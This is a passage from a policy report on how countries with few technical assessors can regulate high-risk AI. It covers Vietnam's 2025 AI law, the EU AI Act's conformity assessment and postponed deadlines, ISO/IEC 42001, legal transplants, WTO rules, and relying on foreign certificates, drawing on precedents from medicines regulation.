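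Compensation may matter more. Under Article 29 of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam, 2025), the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank) must compensate people harmed by a high-risk system even if everyone followed the rules, with exceptions such as force majeure. It may recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this. The text therefore makes the deployer pay first, although Tilleke & Gibbins describe the rule as strict liability for compliant providers.

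A hospital that must pay for harm even without a breach has a strong reason to ask for test results and to write a repayment clause into its contract. Its checks save it money only if they prevent harm, so a file that merely looks complete would not help.

Vietnam also reduces the cost of compliance. The law promises small companies help with assessment costs, along with free sample documents and self-assessment tools. The decree accepts equivalent international technical documentation, so a foreign supplier does not have to write everything again. If these measures reduced the cost of compliance in the earlier example from $40,000 to $15,000, it would be slightly less than the $16,000 expected cost of not complying, even without counting lost contracts.

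### Institutions that copy the form

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development researchers Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when an organisation copies the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere without acquiring the ability to do their work. They compare it to a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one.

The copy survives because outsiders reward what they can see. A foreign funder can easily confirm that a country has an AI law, an agency and a register, but would need much longer to find out whether the agency's inspectors can recognise a faulty triage tool. The agency's staff therefore have more reason to publish another strategy than to spend months on a difficult test. Andrews and his co-authors also warn against "premature load bearing", giving an organisation a task so far beyond its ability that the attempt weakens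 it further.

The idea is persuasive but easy to apply too broadly. In its first year, an imitation regulator looks much like a real one that has just started, because both have a law, an office and few decisions. Their actions over the following years are better evidence, especially whether they ever act against a powerful organisation.

Data protection laws allow a rough test, because many countries adopted them long before they had a working authority. In some countries the law did go unenforced for years. Seychelles passed a data protection act in 2003 but never brought it into force, and replaced it twenty years later. Cape Verde passed its law in 2001, but its data protection commission began work only in 2015. Angola passed its law in 2011 but had no functioning agency until 2019.

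South Africa was also slow, but it eventually enforced its law. Parliament passed the law in 2013 and the regulator didn't start work until 2016, so an observer in 2015 could easily have dismissed the law as an imitation. The regulator gained full enforcement powers in 2021 and issued its first fine in 2023, of 5 million rand, against the government's own Department of Justice.

In Kenya, a court enforced the data protection act while the authority was still new. The act dates from November 2019, and the first commissioner took office in November 2020, the same month the government announced the rollout of a digital identity card. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, challenged the rollout in court. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the rollout decision because the act required the government to assess the risks to personal data first, and it had not done so.

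These cases suggest that a law without a working authority can still come to be enforced, but they are too few to show how often authorities that start late become effective. Fines and judgments also do not prove that companies handle personal data better. The cases suggest that a regulator should watch for decisions against powerful bodies and for people outside the agency who can use the law.

Vietnam's AI regime is too young to judge in this way. Its deadline for a portal that did not exist and its certification duty with no known certifier both fit the idea of mimicry. Its list of high-risk systems fits less well, because it omits hiring and law enforcement, which are on the EU's list, and includes entries on Vietnam's own ethnic policies and 25 on aviation. Officials evidently thought about local uses, even though the country still lacks the people to check them.

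### When a rule can come before the assessors

A country can have good reason to adopt some rules before it can fully check compliance with them, because few people will train as assessors if nobody has to buy an assessment. Nigeria's data protection regulation of 2019 required many organisations to file yearly audits, and the regulator licensed private firms to do this work. These firms were already in business when the country passed a full data protection statute in 2023.

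But demand alone attracts people who sell assessments, whether or not they are good at them. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the incentives resemble those in Gujarat. Auditors also need years of relevant work to qualify, and Vietnam left less than fifteen months between passing its law and the first deadline. That is enough time to retrain experienced auditors and engineers, but not to train new ones. Investors must also believe that the deadline will hold, which became harder after the EU postponed its own high-risk rules.

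People can sue under a rule before the regulator has any technical staff. In the Kenyan case, the judge had to decide whether the government had done a risk assessment before the rollout, which did not require examining software or judging the quality of an assessment. An AI law can create similar duties, such as publishing test results before a public body uses a system, or telling applicants that software rejected them. A duty to make a system "fair" is much harder to enforce this way, because the court would need the experts that the country lacks. Lawsuits also require independent courts and organisations that can afford to bring a case.

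The third argument is that a law gives buyers and regulators more leverage over suppliers. If a hospital asks for test results as a favour, the supplier may reply that no other customer wants them. If the law requires the results, every competing supplier has to provide them. Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact in the country, and those whose systems need certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. This gives an injured patient or an inspector at least somebody to approach.

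This leverage depends on how much the supplier wants to stay. In 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million after investigating it for about three years with the data protection authority. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Meta would be reluctant to lose its tens of millions of users in Nigeria, but a country of 300,000 people could not count on a supplier being as reluctant to leave. Small countries could gain some of this leverage by buying systems together on the same terms.

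Making rules before a regulator can enforce them also has drawbacks. Honest companies pay to comply and may lose business to those that do not. Patients may trust a tool because the law appears to protect them. If companies see for years that the rule is not enforced, a regulator that finally hires inspectors will have to persuade them that this has changed.

A rule that forbids use until an assessor approves the system carries the greatest risk, because every system must then wait for assessors the country lacks. Duties to publish test results, keep records or compensate injured people can work from the start, as long as buyers or courts can act on them. A government can adopt these duties early and require certification for each type of system as assessors become available.

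If certification comes later, assessors still need a way to gain experience. For software that distributes public benefits, the state is both the regulator and the main customer, so it can pay for the first assessments. Vietnam could commission trial assessments of two or three such systems before March 2027. It would learn how many days an assessment takes, and a few people would gain experience of doing one.

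## Choosing foreign laws and standards to adopt

A government can avoid much of the work of writing AI requirements by adopting foreign ones. It still has to decide how to write them into its own law, because that determines who can change them later. It also needs to know how many assessors it would need to apply them. Some foreign rulebooks require hardly any assessors, often because complying with them proves very little.

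### Three ways to import a rule

A health ministry that wants triage tools to meet a foreign testing standard can copy the standard's wording into a national regulation, require compliance with the edition published on a certain date, or require compliance with the standard "as amended from time to time".

| Way of importing | Who controls later changes | Work that stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the text | The national parliament or ministry | Translating it, replacing references to foreign institutions, following amendments to the original |
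| Referring to a dated edition | The foreign publisher writes new editions, but the ministry decides whether to adopt them | Reviewing each new edition |
| Referring to the text as amended | The foreign publisher | Following changes and warning companies about them |

Copying a foreign law or standard into its own rules gives a country the most control but also the most work. If nobody updates the copy when the original changes, the two texts will differ, and companies that sell in both markets will have to satisfy both. Governments usually let others copy their laws freely, but ISO and other publishers sell their standards, so a ministry needs permission to reprint one.

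A law that cites a specific edition of a standard can become outdated when the standard is revised. ISO revised its information-security standard in 2022, and certificates under the 2013 edition stopped being valid after October 2025. A law that still named the 2013 edition after that date would require a certificate that no accredited body issued.

An undated reference cites a standard without fixing the edition. It lets people abroad change a national legal duty without any national vote, which some constitutions forbid. Within the United States, Texas used such a reference in its 2025 AI law, which made compliance with the "most recent version" of a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, part of a legal defence. A month after the governor signed the law, the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and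 climate change from NIST's main AI framework. Texans can vote in federal elections, but people in a foreign country with the same clause would have no say in such changes.

For most technical standards, a small regulator's safest choice is a dated reference that the ministry can update by notice. One or two people have to read each new edition, but parliament does not have to act. Copying foreign text into national law makes more sense for definitions, duties and penalties, which have to fit the country's courts and existing laws.

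### What the main rulebooks require and prove

The rulebooks that governments most often consider differ greatly in how much checking they involve.

| Rulebook | What it requires | What compliance shows | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal duties on risk, data, records, human oversight and accuracy | Usually the provider's own declaration, sometimes a notified body's certificate | Notified bodies for some systems, inspectors for all |
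| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI | An independent certifier found the procedures in place | Certifiers who meet ISO/IEC 42006, possibly from abroad |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Nothing unless someone checks | None |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Nothing, but it supplies tests and a questionnaire | How one system did on certain tests | None, but the company needs an engineer and test data |
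| ASEAN guide | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Nothing unless someone checks | None |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to uses such as exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Act is the only law in the table and the only entry that lets an authority take a system off the market.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, leaves much of its content for the company to decide. The company sets its AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, and goes through a list of 38 controls, such as recording where its data came from. It may leave out a control if it gives a reason. It also chooses which part of the business the certificate covers, so a regulator should read the scope before drawing any conclusion. A country that requires these certificates should also refer to ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers,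 because otherwise a consultant with no experience of AI could issue a certificate that satisfies the law.

NIST's 2023 framework groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which are divided into 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim for. NIST does not issue certificates, although Dias notes that private audits and certifications use the framework. The value of such a certificate depends on who issued it. The framework is free and detailed, so it suits a ministry that needs questions to ask suppliers.

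AI Verify is the only entry whose main output includes measurements of a particular system. Singapore's government launched it in 2022 as a questionnaire about processes, with free software that tests fairness, robustness and how far a model's results can be explained. Companies run it themselves, and it sets no pass mark. The original software handled models that classify or predict from tables and images. For a triage tool built on a language model, a company would use Project Moonshot, a separate tool from the foundation that runs AI Verify. A ministry with no assessors could require suppliers to submit these results, but it would still need someone to decide whether a score is good enough.

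The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. The guide sets out seven principles and draws heavily on an earlier Singaporean framework. It is mainly useful as a shared vocabulary for ten or so governments with very different resources.

### How the EU decides who assesses a system

The EU AI Act provides for two kinds of assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. Otherwise a notified body does it. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the text before the 2026 amendments, assigns them by type of system:

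- **Biometric systems**, such as face recognition in public places, can use either route, depending on which standards the provider has followed.
- **Other listed uses**, such as hiring and education, use internal control only.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the law on that product, which often involves a notified body.

A system can belong to two of these groups. For example, the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and European law usually treats software that guides treatment as a medical device. The European Union's 2026 amendment gives the product procedure priority in such cases, so the triage tool would normally go to a notified body, while a hiring tool would not.

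Under internal control, a company mostly examines its own documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration. No outsider needs to see the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

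A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, according to VDE, a German testing and standards organisation. The notified body can also demand further tests or run its own, and the provider must give it access to the training and test data. Providers may choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. In that case, the market surveillance authority, which checks systems already in use, does the assessment instead.

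#### Why standards matter for biometric systems

Once the EU cites a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A provider of face recognition may assess its own system (internal control) only if it has applied such standards or common specifications, which the Commission can write as substitutes. It must go to a notified body if neither exists or if it applied only part of a standard. If the EU accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part.

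This is sensible because a company can check itself fairly reliably against a detailed standard, which specifies what to measure. If the law only demands "appropriate" accuracy, somebody has to judge what is appropriate, and the seller has an interest in the answer. But it also means that late standards increase the demand for assessors when assessors have the least guidance.

By October 2026 the EU AI Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard to support the Act. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

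BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act. Whether biometric providers can choose not to use a notified body depends on a different set of requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, which cover data, accuracy and human oversight. The new standard therefore does not appear to free a face-recognition company from using one.

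### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and costs would have risen without justification if the duties had not been delayed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for this regulation, also cited delays in designating assessment bodies.

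These delays depended on one another. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and the extended deadline, in August 2025. In October 2026 every standard except EN 18286 was still under development.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute (2026) found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both. Twelve had made partial progress, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither.

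Without a notifying authority, a country cannot designate notified bodies. Hanane Taidi, who heads the testing industry's association TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that the system "cannot fully function" until these authorities exist. The association's members earn money from assessments, but she describes the legal sequence correctly. The 2026 amendment partly addresses the problem by allowing notified bodies for medical devices and some other products to assess the AI in those products for 18 months if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

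Wealth and size do not explain which nine governments were ready, since they included Cyprus, Malta, Lithuania and Slovenia. Cyprus gave all the work to its existing communications regulator, and Finland divided it among agencies that already supervised products. A country with few officials can probably name an authority faster by using one it already has, but naming an authority does not provide it with staff who can test software.

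The Commission wanted the duties to begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this and set fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards may not be ready in time. If the standards on accuracy and data are still missing in December 2027, every new face-recognition system covered by the rules will need a notified body.

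### What this means for a country that copied the text

A country that copied the 2024 text of the EU AI Act and its dates would have had high-risk duties in force since 2 August 2026. Its companies would have to comply more than a year before their European competitors, without the European standards that were supposed to explain how. The EU's postponement would not apply to them, because only the country's own parliament could change its dates.

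The clause on biometric systems could do more lasting damage. If the country has no harmonised standards of its own, providers could never use internal control under a literal copy of the clause. Every face-recognition system would need assessment by a notified body, and the country may have none. The clause reduces the need for assessors in Europe, but the copy would increase it in a country that has few. The drafters can prevent this by listing the standards that count, including foreign ones, and saying what happens until those standards exist.

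A copy of the EU AI Act also assigns work to EU institutions that the adopting country doesn't have. The European Commission can amend parts of the Act as technology changes. Its AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models. The office now also handles these systems' conformity assessments where the law requires an outside body, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even there, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Drafters have to give each of these jobs to a named domestic agency or remove it.

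The EU has also changed the substance of its own rules. It has narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether the AI in many products counts as high-risk. It has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It has also extended simplified documentation to companies with up to 749 employees, within certain financial limits. Nearly every local company in a small economy would fall below that limit, so a country that adopts this change should treat the simplified form as its normal form and design it with care.

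European suppliers may also have less proof of assessment than foreign buyers expect. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new dates, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Orrick adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital abroad could therefore buy a European system in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act.

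Countries that want to join the EU will have to adopt the EU's AI Act eventually. Other countries can copy its duties and have a minister set the starting date for each type of system, by an order issued once a standard and at least one assessor are available. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, which is also the objection to the Commission's original plan. Guaranteeing them a year's notice would address much of that objection.

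### The disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001

Dias calls ISO/IEC 42001 a "ready-made reference point" for governments designing their own assessment rules. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call certification under it a "low bar", because it covers a company's procedures and documents but not how its systems behave in use. They add that almost all the accreditors, certifiers and certified companies are in rich countries.

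The case of FPT Software, a large Vietnamese IT company, supports both views. In January 2026 it announced that it had been certified under the standard. It was the first Vietnamese company to be certified, according to BriefGlance's *Vietnam's FPT Sets AI Governance Standard with Global Certification* (2026), which reads much like a press release. The Swiss company SGS issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB, an American body.

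For Vietnam this was quick and cheap. FPT, a large local developer, submitted its procedures to outside examination, and the state did not have to train a single auditor or accredit a certifier. FPT can also show the result to banks and carmakers abroad. This fits what one of the people Dias interviewed said, that in developing countries mainly companies with international clients pay for such checks, because of rules in rich countries.

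But the certificate covers procedures, so a Vietnamese hospital cannot tell from it whether a particular FPT product works. Using a foreign accreditor and a foreign certifier also creates no new institution in Vietnam, although SGS may have used local staff.

The two papers disagree less than these quotations suggest. Dias also favours testing systems where possible, and says that international standards often need adapting to local languages and laws. The papers disagree mainly about what a poor country should pay for first. Dias accepts organisational checks as a starting point, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard want independent evaluation of the systems themselves.

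For systems that can injure people or cause them to lose a benefit, Galdon Clavell and Magaard have the better argument. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps narrow down suppliers, and a regulator can ask for one without using any assessors' time. But if the law accepts the certificate as proof that a system is safe, companies have little reason to pay for a test as well. The EU commissioned a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the Act.

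### Arguments for and against importing

The strongest argument for adopting foreign rules is that writing new ones takes so much time and expertise. Three years after the European Commission's request, Europe's standards bodies had published only one standard for the AI Act. A country with a dozen AI specialists could have all of them work on its own standards for years and end up with something worse. More people have also checked an international standard for mistakes than would ever read a national one.

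Adopting foreign laws and standards can also help trade. A local developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can use the same certificate in several markets, and foreign suppliers are more likely to enter a small market if they can reuse their documents. Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic already hold certificates under the standard, so requiring one would add little to their costs.

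A foreign rulebook is also harder for local companies to influence. If a ministry writes its own test for credit-scoring software, the country's largest bank may persuade it to leave out whatever the bank's software fails. The bank has much less influence over a committee in Geneva, though large foreign companies have more. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Adopting a foreign rulebook therefore replaces local interested parties with foreign ones, who probably care less about a small country's particular rules.

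The main objection in principle to adopting foreign rules is that the adopting country has no vote on them. Dias cites a United Nations survey of seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN, which found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of them. Even Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which expect to apply the AI Act through their treaty with the EU, attend meetings of the EU's AI Board only as observers. International standards are somewhat more open, because any country's standards body can join ISO and send people to its committees, but this requires the same specialists the adopting country is short of.

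Foreign rules may also fit badly. A standard's list of categories for fairness tests may omit caste or the language a family speaks at home. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers border control and exam scoring, but a country where farmers borrow by mobile phone may worry more about software that sets crop-insurance payments. A country can solve part of this problem by adding local entries to the list, as Vietnam did.

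CEPS estimates that a new quality-management system costs at least EUR 193,000, which is a minor expense for a multinational but may exceed the yearly revenue of a start-up in Kigali. A rule that looks neutral could therefore leave the market to foreign suppliers. Switching to another rulebook also becomes hard after a few years, because companies have paid for certificates and the few local assessors have trained in one method. A dated reference lets the government refuse a new edition, but these investments would still make switching hard.

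Adopting foreign rules can also harm trade. Dias reports that the EU's requirements provoked threats of tariffs and other trade measures, and warns that developing countries with similar rules could face the same pressure without the EU's economic weight. A requirement based on an ISO standard probably carries less of this risk than a copy of the AI Act.

Most of these objections apply more to some parts of a rulebook than others. Rules on keeping records, reporting incidents and securing data need little local adaptation, but the choice of high-risk uses, the acceptable error rates and the groups to include in a fairness test need a lot.

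### What research on legal transplants suggests

Lawyers call a rule that one country takes from another a legal transplant. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard studied such transplants to find out why similar laws work well in some countries and badly in others.

The study divided 49 countries into those that had developed their legal systems largely by themselves and those that had received them from abroad. It classed recipient countries as receptive if they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if their populations already knew its basic principles. It then compared the groups on a combined measure of how well legal institutions worked, built from ratings of matters such as the courts, corruption and the risk that the state would seize property.

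Receptive countries did about as well as the countries where the law originated, while unreceptive ones did clearly worse. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French or German tradition. The researchers think this is because people have to find a law meaningful before they will use it and demand courts that apply it. Lawyers and judges can then improve it case by case. If the law seems foreign to everyone, nobody uses it and it stays unchanged.

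This evidence supports adaptation, but it has limits. Most of the transplants happened in the nineteenth century or earlier, many through colonial rule, which also affected institutions in other ways. The ratings partly reflect the opinions of investors and business analysts. The research also covered whole legal systems, and a standard for the format of test records depends far less on local legal culture than a civil code does.

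The findings matter most for the parts of an AI law that people have to interpret. A country that has enforced a data protection law for several years has lawyers and officials who know what an impact assessment is, so a similar duty for AI has a fair chance of working. Conformity assessment will make sense to officials who already deal with certified medical devices. Where both ideas are new, the government could begin with a duty that people already understand, such as a public office's duty to explain why it rejected an application.

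The study also suggests a test for foreign clauses in a draft law. The ministry can give each clause to a judge, a hospital manager and a software developer, and ask what each would have to do under it. If their answers conflict, the clause needs adapting.

### What world trade rules ask

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how members may regulate products. A member should base its technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal such as safety. Its regulations may not restrict trade more than necessary. If a draft departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members and consider their comments. The WTO's committee recommends allowing 60 days for comments.

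Following an international standard gives a government some legal protection. If its regulation pursues safety or another goal named in the agreement and accords with the standard, WTO judges will presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a complaining country proves otherwise.

The agreement leaves more room for local rules than ministries sometimes assume. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of whether a triage tool misses heart attacks, so a government can reasonably argue that the standard is inadequate for that purpose and require a test on local patients. The government should apply the same test to domestic and foreign tools. Under the agreement, developing countries also need not base their rules on international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

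European standards such as EN 18286 probably do not count as international standards under WTO law. In 2012, in a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. CEN-CENELEC, which publishes the European standards, is not open to all of them. A country may still have good reasons to base its rules on EU standards, but it should not expect the legal presumption given to rules based on international standards.

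The agreement's coverage of AI is also uncertain. It applies to goods, such as a surgical robot or a scanner with built-in software. A triage tool that a hospital uses over the internet may count as a service, and a separate WTO agreement with looser rules on standards would then apply. A cautious ministry can notify its draft anyway, since this takes little work and the comments may include free advice from governments with more specialists.

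### What South Korea and Brazil kept and changed

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU law, it singles out sensitive uses, such as medical devices, hiring, loans and public services, which it calls high-impact AI. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results as far as possible, keep records and provide human oversight. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

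South Korea's AI law leaves out the EU's list of banned practices and its notified bodies. Companies must try to have high-impact systems verified or certified in advance, but they do not have to succeed before selling them. State agencies are supposed to favour verified or certified systems. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. South Korea has many more AI specialists than most countries, but it still chose a law that does not require an assessor for every system. The fines are too small to deter a large company, so the law's effect depends largely on whether public buyers actually favour verified systems.

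Brazil's bill, in the version its Senate approved in December 2024, also divides systems by risk and bans some uses. It gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review, and it requires developers and users of these systems to assess their impact. The data protection authority would coordinate the regime, and existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors. Brazil's 2018 data protection law resembles the EU's, so many Brazilian lawyers already know these ideas, which makes the country receptive by the standards of the transplant research.

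Dias notes that the bill would also let the AI authority and sector regulators accredit professional assessors. A health regulator could then require that assessors of triage tools include a physician, which a general accreditor might not think of. But the regulator would need staff who can tell a competent assessor from a poor one, which is difficult for an agency that has never assessed an AI system.

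## Deciding when to accept foreign certificates and approvals

A regulator that adopts a foreign standard still has to find out whether a particular triage tool meets it. If an assessor abroad has already examined the tool, the regulator can use that work instead of repeating it. How much weight that work deserves depends on what the assessor examined and what the regulator can still check for itself.

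### Four grades of acceptance

The World Health Organization advises regulators of medicines and medical devices on this choice. In its *Good Reliance Practices*, WHO (2021) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the foreign decision without assessing the product again. A regulator can choose among four grades:

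| Grade | What the regulator still decides | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign report as one input | Everything, after a full review of its own | Assess the whole system and read a technical report critically |
| Shortened review | Whether to approve, after checking selected parts | Judge which foreign findings apply locally and examine the rest |
| Unilateral recognition | Which foreign bodies and types of system to accept, and when to stop | Confirm that the product is the same, follow foreign withdrawals and act on local incidents |
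| Mutual recognition | The terms of the agreement, then little about individual systems | The same as for unilateral recognition, and also convince the partner that its own assessors are competent |

A regulator that relies less on foreign reports needs more assessors of its own. A country without a machine-learning engineer has no other evidence to weigh against a foreign report. It may end up approving any system that has a foreign certificate, which is unilateral recognition, without having decided on that policy. A regulator that cannot understand a report depends on it, even though WHO says that reliance "does not imply dependence".

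Mutual recognition agreements mainly help exporters, who can then sell in the partner's market with a certificate issued at home. WHO warns that these agreements take considerable time and resources, since each side has to show that its system is equivalent to the other's. A country with few assessors will find that hard to show, and it will gain little from an agreement if it exports little AI.

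A regulator can rely on foreign assessments to different degrees for different parts of the work. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, gives the example of an authority whose law let it recognise foreign audits of manufacturers but not foreign reviews of technical files. The authority began by recognising the audits and used foreign product reviews to shorten its own. For the triage tool, a ministry might recognise a foreign certificate for information security, shorten its review of the language model, and have its own assessors check the tool's performance on local patients.

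Relying on foreign reports may save less time than a ministry expects. The invented country in the earlier calculation was 1,475 assessor-days short each year. Suppose 30 of its 50 new systems arrive with a usable foreign report, which shortens each review from 40 days to 12. Yearly demand falls from 2,675 days to 1,835, which is still 635 more than the six assessors can work. If foreign reports also cover 27 of the 45 changed systems and cut the review of each change from 15 days to three, the shortage falls to 311 days. Systems that no foreign assessor has examined account for 1,070 of the remaining 1,511 days of work.

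### What to check before accepting a foreign assessment

#### The same version and the same use

Suppose a supplier offers the health ministry version 4.5 of its triage tool, but its certificate is for version 4.2, which a European body assessed for adult patients. Version 4.5 runs on a newer language model and also handles children, so the certificate, though genuine, provides little evidence about it.

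At every level of reliance, WHO tells regulators to verify that the product is the same as the one assessed abroad. IMDRF recommends starting with the definition of an "essentially identical" device from Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, which covers technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and the results of safety and performance studies. For an AI system, the regulator should also compare the model version, any further training, standing instructions, filters, alarm thresholds and interface languages.

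The supplier can sign a declaration on each of these points and give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the tool runs on the supplier's own servers, the regulator cannot check the files itself, but it can require a version number on every output and advance notice of changes.

#### The full report

A certificate gives the result of an assessment and perhaps its scope. The assessment report should show which patients the assessors tested the system on, which errors they found and which conditions they attached. *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices*, a study for South Africa, surveyed six national medicines regulators about shortened reviews. The regulators required the same application the foreign agency had received and that agency's unredacted report.

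Small regulators often struggle to get such reports, because foreign authorities have little reason to negotiate confidentiality agreements with them. WHO suggests asking the manufacturer, which often has a copy. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) now does something similar for quality-system audits. Since April 2026, companies applying for a device dealer's licence have had to submit the latest audit report with the certificate, according to HSA's *Medical Devices Industry Briefing* (2026). If an AI supplier refuses to hand over the report, the regulator can still do a full review or reject the application.

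#### The competence and independence of the issuer

The regulator should check whether the issuer's accreditation covers this kind of assessment, who paid for the work, and whether anyone ran the system. It should also ask whether the issuer examined the product or relied on someone else's approval. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment where possible.

Some approvals involve no outside assessment. IMDRF describes a regulator that found its foreign counterpart exempted low-risk devices from registration, so it limited reliance to the riskier devices that the counterpart did assess. The CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU law, raises the same problem for AI. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a hiring tool will carry this mark after self-assessment alone. A country that accepts "CE-marked AI" without naming the assessment route would be relying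 on many suppliers' assessments of their own products.

#### Local differences

WHO asks regulators to confirm that foreign findings apply locally, for example by comparing patients in the two countries, their other illnesses and the medicines they take. For the triage tool, the comparison would also cover the languages patients speak, how nurses write notes, how many doctors are on duty and how often the internet connection fails. An assessor can list the differences in a day or two with a nurse and a physician. Each difference that could change the tool's advice then needs evidence from the supplier or a local test.

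#### What ends the acceptance

The approval should state in advance when it lapses or comes up for review. Suitable triggers include:

- a change to the system or its use beyond agreed limits;
- a decision by the issuer to withdraw, suspend or restrict its own approval;
- the issuer's loss of its accreditation or legal designation;
- local incidents or test results that contradict the foreign findings;
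- a fixed expiry date.

The regulator will not learn of most of these events unless someone is required to report them. IMDRF suggests that regulators require manufacturers to report changes and foreign regulators' actions, and that they keep the right to change or end the whole programme. A hospital may not be able to stop using its triage software immediately, so the regulator should also state in the approval whether existing users may continue for a limited time.

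### What reliance has achieved in medicines and devices

#### Review times

Most evidence on reliance concerns how long approval takes. The Caribbean Regulatory System serves 15 member states with a combined 17 million people, and began with one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers. It accepts only medicines that a designated foreign authority or WHO has already approved. Its staff confirm that the product is the same as the one already approved, review key parts of the file and send a recommendation to governments, which make the final decision. Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020) analysed the dates of 21 approvals in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*.

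Southern African regulators share full assessments through ZaZiBoNa, named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. Assessors from two countries review an application, the other active members discuss their report, and each country then decides for itself. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the nine active members and gives review times for the 333 applications assessed by December 2021.

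Two other papers allow comparisons over time. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, a review of published research, includes figures for joint reviews in East Africa. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes how Zimbabwe used shortened reviews for a vaginal ring and a long-acting injection. The table gives medians, except for the two Zimbabwean products and the national times under ZaZiBoNa.

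| Scheme | Comparison | With reliance or joint review |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Regulatory System | No earlier baseline | 57.5 days in 2017, 148 days in 2018 |
| ZaZiBoNa | Over 650 days in some member countries in 2020 | 12 months to a joint recommendation |
| East African joint reviews | 553 days in 2015 | 259 days in 2023 |
| Zimbabwe's shortened reviews | 516 to 1,673 days from 2003 to 2015 | 133 days and 159 days |

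None of these comparisons comes from an experiment, and some are weaker than they look. ZaZiBoNa's 12 months covers only the time to a recommendation, while the national figures cover the time to final approval. Only two of the nine regulators in the survey thought the scheme shortened approval times. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that the scheme's yearly median times ranged from 5 to 18 months, and that no company in an industry survey received its joint report within the official time limit.

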